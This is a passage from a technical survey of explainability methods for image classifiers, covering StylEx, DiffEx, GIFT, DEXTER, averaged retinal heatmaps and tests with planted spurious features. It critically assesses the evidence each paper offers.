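Unlike concept bottleneck models, StylEx does not need someone to list the concepts it can use. It edits real images, records how a classifier's output changes, and shows people the edits with the largest effects. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining in Style* (2021) and applied it to faces, pets, wild cats, birds, leaves and retinal scans. The method needs narrow image sets like these because an image generator first has to learn to redraw every picture in the set.

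### How StylEx finds attributes

The generator is a StyleGAN2, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network, the discriminator, mistakes for real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart. A long list of numbers, the style coordinates, controls the image StyleGAN2 generates. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property.

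An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to draw convincing images, but these may lack details that matter to the classifier. Lang and colleagues therefore include the classifier in the training. An encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a list of numbers, to which they add the classifier's output $C(x)$. The generator $G$ turns the combined list into style coordinates and redraws the image as $x'=G(E(x),C(x))$. The training minimises

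$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rec}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big].$$

The first term is low when the discriminator classifies $x'$ as real, and the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth. The third penalises differences between $x'$ and $x$. The last is zero when the classifier gives the same probabilities for both images.

A search procedure called AttFind then looks for coordinates that affect the classifier's output. To explain "old", for example, it takes faces classified as "young", moves each coordinate up and down by a fixed amount, and measures the change in the output for "old". It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, sets aside the faces on which this edit had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when no faces remain or it has selected enough coordinates.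 People then look at the edits and name them.

This average change resembles the causal concept effect, with a coordinate in place of a named concept. But AttFind's list does not rank coordinates by overall effect. Suppose the edit for glasses raises the output for "old" by 3 on 60 of 100 faces, the edit for grey hair does so on 55 and the edit for wrinkles on 30, and none of them changes the output on the other faces. AttFind picks glasses first and sets those 60 faces aside. If grey hair raises the output on only 5 of the remaining 40 faces and wrinkles raise it on 30, AttFind picks wrinkles next, although grey hair affects more faces overall.

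AttFind also drops any coordinate if increasing it and decreasing it both raise the average output. So if a classifier treated both very dark and very bright X-rays as abnormal, brightness would not appear in the explanation.

### Recognising the attributes

Lang and colleagues tested whether people could tell the attributes apart. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and chose which of two other animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second test, Lang and colleagues changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 random images and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped.

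The table compares StylEx with an earlier method that uses an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes. The "AttFind only" column shows results for AttFind with an ordinary StyleGAN2.

| Classifier | Recognised: earlier method | Recognised: StylEx | Flipped: earlier method | Flipped: AttFind only | Flipped: StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
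| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy / sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats / dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | not tested | not tested | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Retinas with / without macular oedema | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

On leaf images, people recognised the two methods' attributes equally well, but editing one method's attributes flipped the classifier's decision on 14.6% of the images, while editing the other's flipped it on 91.2%. People can therefore recognise an attribute even if it has little effect on the classifier.

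Other participants described each edit in one to four words. They all used the word "glasses" for the strongest age attribute, and their descriptions of each StylEx attribute, except one, had a word in common.

*[Re] Explaining in Style* (van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) repeated both user studies with 30 people each. Participants recognised 94.0% of the gender attributes and 97.8% of the age attributes. Their descriptions of the edits agreed less than in the original study. For "glasses", 90% used the same word, but only 30% did for an edit to the teeth and 37% for an edit to skin brightness. According to the paper's text, a majority agreed on everything except skin colour, but the 30% figure for teeth contradicts this.

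van de Geijn and colleagues also found the same main age attributes as the original study, but they used its trained weights, so this mainly confirms that they had rebuilt the software correctly. Training their own version on handwritten 8s and 9s proved unstable. The run that succeeded used a faulty classifier that always answered "8", so it couldn't test whether including the classifier in the training helps. A second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained models on three datasets at low resolution and ran a study with 54 people. It supports the original claims, with the caveat that its poorer images prevent a direct comparison.

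### Ten edits for a face, forty for a cat

Choosing attributes by their measured effect gave higher flip rates than the earlier method. That method selects coordinates by their correlation with the class, much as ConExp compares images with and without a concept. With an ordinary StyleGAN2 in both cases, switching to AttFind raised the flip rate for gender from 14.3% to 82.7%. The comparison somewhat favours AttFind, because the test measures the same effect on the output that AttFind uses to select attributes.

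Including the classifier in the generator's training made almost no difference on faces, where an ordinary generator already draws glasses and grey hair, but a large difference on leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. The ordinary generator drew only healthy retinas, so AttFind had no signs of disease to find.

On cats and dogs, editing ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision for only a quarter of the images, and it took 40 to flip 94%. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between the two animals. That seems plausible, since young and old faces have the same layout, while cats and dogs differ in the muzzle, ears, eyes and fur. The number of attributes needed also depends on how far each edit moves its coordinate, not only on the classifier.

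Cats and dogs are more alike than teapots and zebras, so if this pair needs 40 attributes, a short list is unlikely to account for a classifier with many unrelated classes. Flips after that many edits are also harder to interpret. The second replication found that the generated images became less realistic as more attributes changed, so some of the 94% may have flipped because they looked strange.

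### What a flip leaves open

The flip test doesn't need a known rule or human annotation. The classifier processes the edited image, so the change in its output is measured directly. The cause of the change is less certain, because training rewards the generator for any detail that preserves the classifier's output, including faint patterns that people can't see. An edit that adds glasses might also add such a pattern, and participants would still answer "glasses". Photographing the same people with and without glasses would show whether the glasses alone have the same effect.

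The list can also be incomplete even when the flip rate is high. For the network with the score $2s+c$, changing the shape flips every answer, so AttFind could set aside all the images after its first choice and stop. The flip rate would be 100%, but the explanation would omit colour, which the network also uses.

The search can't find attributes that the generator is unable to draw. Checking that the classifier gives the same output for the original and the redrawn image may not reveal this gap, because the generator receives the classifier's output as an input and could make up for a missing detail with a different one. For instance, if it could not draw earrings, it might draw fuller lips to keep the output "female". The outputs would then match even though the search had missed the classifier's reliance on earrings.

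Running StylEx on the Two4Two animals would test for all of these problems, because Sixt and colleagues have already measured how legs, colour and block shape affect their network.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight classification tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists interpreted the attributes StylEx found.

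Some attributes were signs doctors already knew. Adding spoke-shaped opacities to the lens raised the predicted probability of cataract, and widening the retinal veins raised the predicted probability that someone smoked. These results are more informative than TCAV's finding that stripes matter for zebras, because the researchers measured how each edit changed the classifier's output. However, the results can't show which attributes the search missed.

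The most useful result was that thicker eyeliner, which nobody would have listed as an attribute to test, raised the prediction of low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner attribute was also correlated with the prediction that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up a confounder, which would need fixing before anyone used the classifier.

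Interpreting an attribute is less reliable than measuring its effect. The paper's abstract says that underexposed X-rays raised the prediction of abnormality, but its results section says that overexposed, darker ones did. A thicker pale ring around the cornea surprisingly lowered the prediction of high blood sugar, although both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. The panel suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme that supplied the photographs, but this is unconfirmed. The experts could see some other attributes changing but could not describe them.

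Lang and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limitation, which is that StyleGAN works well on images with standard poses and backgrounds but can struggle when backgrounds, poses and distances vary, as in ordinary clinical photographs of skin. Each new set of images also needs a new generator. According to van de Geijn and colleagues, training one took the original researchers about a week on eight graphics processors.

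### Editing with text-to-image models

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, replace the purpose-trained generator with Stable Diffusion XL, a general text-to-image model. Their method, DiffEx, shows sample images to the language model GPT-4, which writes a tree of attributes, such as "facial hair", then "beard", then "goatee". An editing tool applies an attribute $s$ to each of $N$ images, and the attribute's score is the classifier's average output on the edited images:

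$$f(s)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}C\big(g(x_i,s)\big),$$

where $g(x_i,s)$ is image $x_i$ after the edit. To avoid testing every combination, DiffEx keeps the best few branches of the tree, adds more specific attributes to them, and retains those that raise the score further.

Kazimi and colleagues show examples of this approach with food, buildings and outfits, as well as faces, animals, leaves and retinas. Adding a tractor or a dirt road makes the classifier rate a place as more rural, and removing the decoration from a plate makes it rate a meal as more like fast food. In the pet images, adding a collar raises the score for "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs.

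The only evidence for the new kinds of image is such examples. Kazimi and colleagues don't report how many of the classifiers' answers their edits change, and their user studies cover only birds and faces. Each classifier for food, places or clothing has only two possible answers, such as "urban" and "rural". DiffEx works on more varied pictures, but it has not been shown to explain a classifier with hundreds of unrelated classes.

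In one study, 50 people rated the edits from 1 to 5. They gave 3.4 for birds and 3.7 for faces for showing the intended change, but only 3.2 for both for leaving everything else alone. Kazimi and colleagues consider this a success, though 3.2 is barely above the scale's midpoint. They acknowledge that unintended changes may affect the classifier's output.

In another study, 35 people chose which of four attributes an edited bird picture showed. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. But participants in the DiffEx condition also saw the name of the attribute, which was the answer, so the result is weak evidence that DiffEx's edits are clearer.

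DiffEx also lists ten attributes for each kind of image, compared with the three to eight it lists for StylEx. But the StylEx lists contain only the attributes mentioned in its paper, and the two methods explained different classifiers, which may rely on different features. Some of the extra attributes are also not really explanations. For a classifier that detects retinal disease, the top attribute is "glaucoma", itself a retinal disease. This shows that the classifier responds to whatever the image editor draws for "glaucoma", but not which visible sign it uses.

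StylEx can find only attributes that its generator can draw. DiffEx shares this limit and also depends on a language model to list the attributes. StylEx found the effect of X-ray exposure without anyone suggesting it, whereas a list of anatomical features would have left it out. Kazimi and colleagues concede that their list may miss relevant attributes in specialised fields.

### Directions for a whole dataset

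Another approach doesn't require naming attributes in advance or tying the generator to one classifier. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) use a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds it with a diffusion model. They report that changing these numbers in a direction found from a single image can flip a classifier's answers across an entire dataset. Someone still has to look at the edited images to work out what the direction changes, and it may change several properties at once.

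*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) works with the representation that a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, computes for an image. One of its two procedures reverses a single component of this representation. The other approximates the classifier with a linear one, whose weights are $w$, and moves the representation $z$ along a component $v_k$ until the linear score changes sign:

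$$\delta=-\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\,v_k,\qquad w^{\top}(z+\delta)=-w^{\top}z .$$

With this second procedure, a flip can't show that a component is important, because the formula makes every component flip the linear score unless $w^{\top}v_k$ is exactly zero. The length of the step is more informative. If $w^{\top}z=2$ and $v_k$ has length 1, a component with $w^{\top}v_k=1$ needs a step of length 4, and one with $w^{\top}v_k=0.01$ needs a step of length 400. The original classifier also has to process the edited image, since the linear version only approximates it.

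*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) applies a counterfactual method to ImageNet as well as to celebrity faces. It uses a visual explanation to find the region to change, then edits that region with a diffusion model. It explains one image at a time, so it doesn't provide a global explanation.

### Averaging heatmaps of the retina

Heatmaps can provide a global explanation without any image editing if the same pixel shows the same part of the subject in every image. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, call such images aligned. Their example is a set of wide-angle retinal photographs, which line up well once the right eyes are mirrored. For a disease $l$, they average the Grad-CAM heatmaps $E_i^l$ of the $n_l$ images that show the disease:

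$$E^l=\frac1{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\hat p_i(l)\,E_i^l .$$

The weight $\hat p_i(l)$ is the predicted probability of the disease, so uncertain predictions count for less.

A network trained to recognise three diseases achieved AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98. The average map for glaucoma was brightest around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and where the damage occurs. The map for retinal detachment was brightest in the upper right of the retina, where detachment is more common, but it also highlighted the bottom right corner of the image, which shows no retina.

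To check the maps against the network, Engelmann and colleagues averaged them into one map and gradually replaced image regions with random noise, starting with the least important, until only noise remained. They then started from noise and restored the regions, again starting with the least important. The network's training images had included noisy patches, so noise was not a new kind of input.

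Erasing half of the image barely reduced accuracy, and the most important 5% was enough for an AUC above 0.8 on glaucoma. This supports the map less strongly than it seems to, because part of the erased half shows no retina. A mask that kept only the middle of the image might do nearly as well, and comparing the two would show how much the heatmaps add.

The least important 5% alone gave AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7, although this region also lies outside the retina. Something there must predict disease, and Engelmann and colleagues suspect a flaw in the data. They point out that the network works well without the region. However, the network may still use the region when it is present, as with the captions on photographs of cabs. Because the images are aligned, one could easily test this directly by swapping the corners of a healthy and a diseased image and recording the network's output.

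The average map could also look the same whether the network used a different small spot in each image or the whole area every time. Like any heatmap, it can't show whether the colour, size or shape of the optic disc matters.

Engelmann and colleagues say the method applies only to aligned images, which are common in medicine but rare among unprocessed natural photographs. They suggest that a camera fixed to a car might produce sufficiently aligned images, and that software could align other photographs by detecting and cropping the objects in them. Cropping would center the zebra in every picture, but its head could still be on the left in one and the right in another.

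## One method on rendered objects, faces and street scenes

Heatmaps can be averaged only across images that line up, but a description such as "red metal object" means the same thing wherever the object is. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) turn edits of single images into such descriptions. They applied their method to CLEVR's rendered scenes, CelebA's faces and BDD-OIA's street scenes, so we can see how the evidence changes as the images become more varied. The figures below come from the first version of the paper. A revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

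### From edited images to a rule

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a CLEVR scene contains a red metal object and 0 if it doesn't, and the user doesn't know this rule. GIFT searches for the rule in five stages.

First, an image generator changes a scene slightly until the classifier's answer flips. It may turn a red metal ball purple, or add a red metal ball to a scene that had none. On CLEVR, GIFT uses OCTET, a method that can add, remove, move or recolour single objects. OCTET needs access to the classifier's internals to calculate which changes will flip the answer.

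In the second stage, a captioning model compares the two versions of the scene and describes the difference, for instance "the red thing became purple". One caption can fit many rules for how the classifier decides. If a red metal ball turns brown and the classifier's output drops from 1 to 0, the classifier may detect red objects or red metal objects, or it may be responding to the new brown ball.

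In the third stage, a large language model (LLM) receives all the captions, each with the direction of the flip, and proposes rules that fit most of them. It receives no images, and its instructions identify the classes only as 0 and 1, so it can't guess the rule from the class names.

Both models can make mistakes, so the fourth stage tests each proposed rule on 200 images, half of which the classifier assigns to each class. A model that answers questions about pictures records whether the concept $c$ is present in each image. GIFT compares these records with the classifier's answers $y$:

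$$\mathrm{DI}(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)} .$$

The entropy $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and the mutual information $I(c;y)$ is how much knowing the answer reduces that uncertainty. The score is 1 if the answer always shows whether the concept is present, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

This is only a correlation, so GIFT tests the high-scoring concepts by editing images. An image editor adds each concept to the images that lack it and removes it from those that have it. GIFT then estimates the absolute value of the causal concept effect, using the classifier's predicted labels (0 or 1) instead of its probabilities. If 120 of 200 edits flip the label in the direction the rule predicts and 10 flip it in the opposite direction, the effect is (120 − 10)/200, or 55%.

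In the last stage, the user combines rules and tests the combinations in the same way. One ResNet-34 classifier trained on "red metal object" needed this step. The LLM had proposed only "red object", with an effect of 43%, and "metal object", with 12%. "Red object or metal object" scored 17%, and "red metal object" scored 62%.

### Eleven of twelve rules on CLEVR

Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on CLEVR scenes, one for each pairing of six rules with two types of network. Each classified at least 96% of the validation images correctly, so the labelling rule is a good guide to what they learned. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the true rule had the largest effect after the first four stages. GIFT succeeded in all the trials except the one with the ResNet-34 just described.

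| True rule: the scene contains a... | Effect, ResNet-34 | Effect, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | 62% | 63% |
| Purple object | 71% | 70% |
| Metal object | 24% | 37% |
| Rubber object | 30% | 31% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67% | 72% |
| Red metal object | 62% (after combining rules) | 71% |

The LLM proposed the true rule in 11 trials, and the rule ranked first in the editing test each time, but in two of those trials it was the only proposal. In the other nine, the true rule also had the highest correlation score, sometimes by a much larger margin. For the transformer trained on "metal object", the effects of "metal object" and "red metal object" in the editing test were 37.4% and 36.4%, a difference of about two images in 200. Their correlation scores were 83.4% and 14.7%.

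The CLEVR results therefore don't show that editing helps choose between rules. This is probably because colour and material vary independently in these scenes, so a concept rarely correlates with the answer unless it is part of the rule. A version of CLEVR in which most red objects were metal would test the editing stage better.

The rules also suited the captioning model, which was trained on pairs of CLEVR images in which no object changed shape or size and couldn't describe such changes. Zablocki and colleagues therefore left out rules about shape and size, so we can't tell from the 11 successes whether GIFT would recover "the scene contains a cube". The starting scenes were easy for OCTET too, because its own generator had produced them, so it didn't first have to reproduce an existing picture.

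To test the value of comparing images, Zablocki and colleagues kept the edited images but had a model describe each image separately. The LLM then proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers, those trained on "purple object" and "metal object". They conclude that comparing the two images directly is essential. This is plausible because a description of a whole scene may not mention the one object that changed. But they also replaced a captioning model trained on CLEVR with a general one, which may account for some of the difference. Using the same general model to describe the changes would separate the two causes.

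### When a true rule has a small effect

The true rule, "metal object", had an effect of only 24% with the ResNet-34, whereas a perfect editor should produce an effect near 100%. The classifier was nearly always right on ordinary scenes, and the correlation score for "metal object" was 88.9%, so the low effect must come mainly from the edited images.

One likely reason is that the editor has to remove every metal object to change the answer. CLEVR has eight colours but only two materials, so a scene with a purple object often has just one, while a scene with a metal object usually has several. If the editor removed any given object 80% of the time, the answer would flip in 80% of scenes with one purple object but only 41% of scenes with four metal objects ($0.8^4$).

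The transformer's results fit this explanation. Adding a red metal object can change its answer only in scenes without metal, about half of the images. An effect of 36.4% across all images therefore means that roughly 73% of the additions to those scenes changed the answer. If adding a metal object of any colour worked equally well, additions would account for nearly all of the 37.4% effect for "metal object", and removals for almost none.

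Failed removals can't fully explain the result for the ResNet-34. If every addition had worked, the effect would have been about 50% even if every removal had failed, so at least half of the additions must have failed too. The editor can draw metal, since "red metal object" had an effect of 62% on another ResNet-34, but it may do so less convincingly when the description doesn't name a colour.

An incomplete rule can also have a large effect. For example, if half of the scenes given to the classifier for red metal objects contain one and the other half contain nothing red, a perfect editor that removed all red objects would flip the answer in every scene of the first half. If it then added a red object to each of the other scenes, and half of the added objects were metal, it would flip the answer in half of those scenes too. The incomplete rule "red object" would have an effect of 75%, more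 than GIFT measured for any of the true rules. The effect can therefore help to rank rules for one classifier, but no particular value shows that a rule is complete.

### An easier test on CLEVR

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report a perfect score on CLEVR in *TextCAM*, but their test is much easier. TextCAM explains predictions on single images by adding words to a heatmap. It finds words that match the activations behind a prediction using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space.

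The test scenes contained a red or blue cube or ball, and some also had yellow cylinders as distractors. One classifier classified the scenes by the object's shape and another by its colour. TextCAM selected one of six words for each of 100 images per classifier, and was right every time.

The right word was always the name of the correct class. A method that only repeated the classifier's answer would also score 100% if the classifier made no mistakes, so the test can't distinguish a good explanation from a repeated answer. Zhao and colleagues didn't score any other method on it. GIFT's LLM had no class names to repeat and had to propose the rule itself.

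Zhao and colleagues also trained a shape classifier on images in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow. The correct word to explain this classifier's decision could therefore be a colour, even though the classes are shapes. When they suppressed 175 colour-carrying channels out of the network's 2,048, accuracy on colour-balanced images rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, which suggests that the classifier had relied on colour. However, a separate linear classifier had selected the channels, so the improvement is little evidence of the accuracy of TextCAM's words. Comparing the words with the measured effect of recolouring each object would be a more informative test.

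### Faces without a known rule

Zablocki and colleagues explained a network that classifies CelebA faces as old or young. Nobody knows the network's full rule, so the explanation has to be judged by the measured effects and by whether the concepts make sense.

Most of GIFT's components were also replaced. A diffusion-based method generated the counterfactuals, Pixtral, a general vision-language model, described the changes, and a different LLM proposed the concepts. Differences from the CLEVR results may therefore be due to these models as well as to the images.

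Pixtral listed many changes for each pair of faces, including some that hadn't happened. From these captions, the LLM proposed 27 concepts for "old". The correlation scores showed that some were irrelevant, such as "detailed background", which scored 0.2%. Zablocki and colleagues report effects for seven of the concepts and for combinations of them. The table shows some of these effects.

| Concept | Correlation score | Effect |
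|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 6.5% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles on the forehead | 26.4% | 8.5% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Receding hairline and forehead wrinkles | 47.8% | 8.2% |
| Glasses and forehead wrinkles | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| Glasses and wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes | 65.6% | 26.8% |

Ranking the concepts by correlation now gives a different order from ranking them by effect, as one would expect when features of old age occur together. Glasses have the largest effect of any single concept, although four others correlate more strongly with the answer. Zablocki and colleagues suggest that this reflects a bias in the training data, where glasses often appear with the label "old". StylEx also identified glasses as the strongest attribute for an age classifier, which gives the finding some independent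 support, though the classifier was a different one.

The order of the single concepts is uncertain, however. The difference between glasses and wrinkles around the eyes is three images in 200. Glasses are also easier to paint onto a face than a convincing receding hairline or wrinkled neck, so the ranking may partly reflect how well the editor can paint each concept.

Zablocki and colleagues interpret the low effects as an encouraging sign that the classifier doesn't rely too much on any one attribute. But on CLEVR, a completely correct rule had an effect of only 24%. Low effects on faces could likewise come from poor edits. Calculating the effect only from edits that people judged successful would help distinguish a robust classifier from a weak editor.

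The combinations show another problem with counting flipped answers. Glasses and forehead wrinkles have a larger effect together (24.1%) than the sum of their separate effects (19.0%). This can happen if a face is 3 points from the classifier's threshold and each edit moves it 2 points closer. Neither edit alone flips the answer, so each gets an effect of 0, but making both edits flips it. Averaging changes in the classifier's output, as Goyal and colleagues did, would also count the effects of edits that don't flip the answer.

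Adding forehead wrinkles to a receding hairline produced no such gain, and every combination with an effect above 20% included glasses. As with StylEx's many edits to cats and dogs, some answers may also have flipped because the picture looked less natural. Redrawing the same regions without adding the attributes would show how often this happens.

So the editor is the main weakness on faces. Pixtral's invented changes do less harm because the correlation score can remove concepts unrelated to the classifier's answers.

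### A planted bias in street scenes

BDD-OIA contains pictures taken from inside cars, with labels for what the driver could safely do next. The classifier that Zablocki and colleagues explained predicts whether the car can turn right. It came from the earlier study that introduced OCTET, whose researchers deliberately biased the training data by labelling every image with a vehicle on the left as "cannot turn right", in addition to the images that deserved this label. If the classifier learned this bias, one part of its rule is known, but the rest is not.

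GIFT's LLM proposed 13 concepts for "cannot turn right". Three had correlation scores well above the others and went on to the editing test:

| Concept | Correlation score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% |

GIFT found the bias, and an effect of 45% should alert anyone who inspects the classifier. Editing also changed the ranking here, since the concept with the highest correlation had the smallest effect. But the planted bias ranked second, and the top concept, "dense traffic", is hard to interpret. Adding dense traffic may also put vehicles in the left lane, so its large effect could come entirely from the bias. Adding vehicles to every lane except the left one would show whether traffic elsewhere matters. The concept GIFT found for the bias is also narrower than the planted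 one, which applied to any vehicle on the left, not just dense traffic.

Zablocki and colleagues ran the comparison without counterfactuals on this dataset. An LLM that was given only the class names and asked to imagine possible biases didn't suggest the left lane. It also missed the bias when it received separate descriptions of the original and edited images. In the earlier OCTET study, people looked directly at the counterfactual images, and 35% missed the bias. Counterfactuals thus seem necessary for finding it, although most people found it without GIFT's later stages.

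This is still only one bias in one classifier, and the classifier came from a study in which most participants had already identified the bias from OCTET's images. Planting ten biases, some involving the weather or the time of day, would give a success rate that could be compared with the one on CLEVR.

Describing the changes is probably the weakest step on street scenes. A counterfactual may move several cars and alter the lighting, and Pixtral's captions are long and sometimes wrong. The LLM needed at least 20 pairs of images to identify the bias reliably, compared with about three for a CLEVR rule. Zablocki and colleagues also included a handwritten example caption in Pixtral's instructions. If that caption described traffic lane by lane, it may have helped Pixtral mention the relevant feature.

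Like StylEx, GIFT is limited to what its generator can draw. The researchers note that the method they used for faces can't test the importance of an object's position, so they returned to OCTET for the street scenes.

### Global reports without a dataset

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, also use an LLM to write global explanations, but start from the classifier alone. DEXTER begins with a sentence such as "a picture of a..." followed by blanks. A language model called BERT fills the blanks, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier scores the drawing. DEXTER then adjusts a list of numbers that steers BERT's choice of words, so that later drawings score higher for the chosen class. For one class, it minimises

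$$\mathcal L=-\log n-\sum_i\log s_{i,y_i},$$

where $n$ is the classifier's probability for the class, $y_i$ is the best word so far for blank $i$, and $s_{i,y_i}$ is BERT's probability for that word. The second term keeps BERT close to words that have worked well. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, DEXTER's drawings activated the target class 75% of the time on average with this term and 12% without it.

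To write a report on a class, DEXTER generates 50 images that the classifier strongly assigns to that class. A vision-language model describes the images, and a second copy of the model summarises the descriptions and points out possible biases.

DEXTER uses images drawn by Stable Diffusion, so it doesn't need training photographs, which may be private, but it cannot compare nearly identical images as GIFT does. If DEXTER explained the classifier for red metal objects, its images should all contain such an object. They might also all contain a grey floor or a blue cube because Stable Diffusion tends to draw them, and DEXTER's report could list these as reasons for the classifier's decisions.

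Carnemolla and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They gave the search misleading starting words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and reported that it still recovered features of the right class. They also took the most prominent feature from each report and added it to the prompt for new images, which raised the classifier's output. The second check resembles GIFT's editing test, but it doesn't isolate the feature, because a new prompt can change the whole picture.

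To test the reports on biased data, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish faces of people in their twenties from those of people in their fifties. One training set was balanced by gender, and the other overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older one. People who knew about these biases gave the reports average ratings between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5. The reports also closely resembled others that the same procedure had generated from the training images, with similarity scores from 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 means identical in meaning.

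Neither result shows that the reports describe the classifiers correctly. Participants knew what the datasets contained but not how much each classifier relied on gender. A report based on the training images describes those images, but the classifier may ignore their biases, as the network trained on mostly red horizontal bars did. The same LLM would probably write similar reports on two age classifiers anyway, so the similarity between the reports for the biased and balanced classifiers would be a useful baseline. Making faces look more male or female without changing their apparent age would test the claim about gender directly.

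A different experiment gives better evidence that DEXTER finds useful words. A CelebA classifier for blonde hair was trained on few images of blond men, and its accuracy on the worst group of images was 47.7%. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to sort the photographs into groups, then trained a classifier to do well on every group. Its accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 90.0% when the same training used the true group labels. The words therefore identified groups that matter for accuracy. This doesn't verify the rest of a DEXTER report. DEXTER found the words without a dataset, but the sorting and retraining required photographs.

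Running DEXTER on the 12 CLEVR classifiers would let researchers compare each report with a known rule. This would require Stable Diffusion to draw CLEVR scenes, and Zablocki and colleagues have already used a version adapted to those scenes.

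## Biases planted in real photographs

In the street scenes that GIFT explained, researchers knew one part of the classifier's rule because they had planted it. The same approach works with any photographs. A tester adds a feature that predicts one class, trains a network on the altered images and checks whether an explanation reveals the feature. Kim and colleagues did this with captions, and Yang and Kim did it with pasted dogs. In both experiments the testers knew which concept to score, which someone inspecting a finished classifier usually doesn't know.

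### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this knowledge matters. They used X-rays of hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group.

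They then checked that the network used the planted feature. For a class $j$, their spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_j=P\big[f(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer for an image without the feature and $x^{+}$ is the same image with the feature added. If the tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays from other age groups into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if its scores were below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

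The upper threshold is convincing, but the lower one doesn't prove that a network ignores the feature. For the network with the score $2s+c$, painting a blue square red raises the score from −3 to −1, which doesn't change the answer. The network's spurious score for red is therefore 0, so the network would count as normal even though it uses colour.

### When the tester knows the feature

Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the maps from four heatmap methods resembled an ideal map that marks only the planted feature. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical, values above 0.75 are high, and values between 0.2 and 0.4 are weak. Each cell gives the range across the four methods.

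| Images | Tag, spurious network | Tag, normal network | Blur, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag, but often almost as strongly for networks that supposedly ignored it. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal network's maps came closer to the ideal than the spurious network's (0.76 against 0.71). Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, since a normal network can still respond weakly to the tag. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks and image lightness, suggests another reason. It argues that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

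TCAV did better on visible features. On the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues scored the planted features alongside parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, and did not falsely indicate reliance on the tag in normal networks. But TCAV was poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

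Even when a feature is known, its concept vector may be entangled with other features, as in Elements. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that CAVs often classify their examples accurately while relying heavily on features that occur alongside the concept but are not part of it.

### When the tester does not know the feature

TCAV gives no score for a concept that nobody tests. The scores of the other concepts might still reveal a problem, for instance if a network that uses the tag relies less on the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues compared these scores between spurious and normal networks and found no significant difference for any of the planted features.

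With so few ordinary concepts, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Even a clear difference would be hard to use, because someone inspecting a single network has no clean version to compare it with. A low score for "wrist" also wouldn't lead them to look for a hospital tag.

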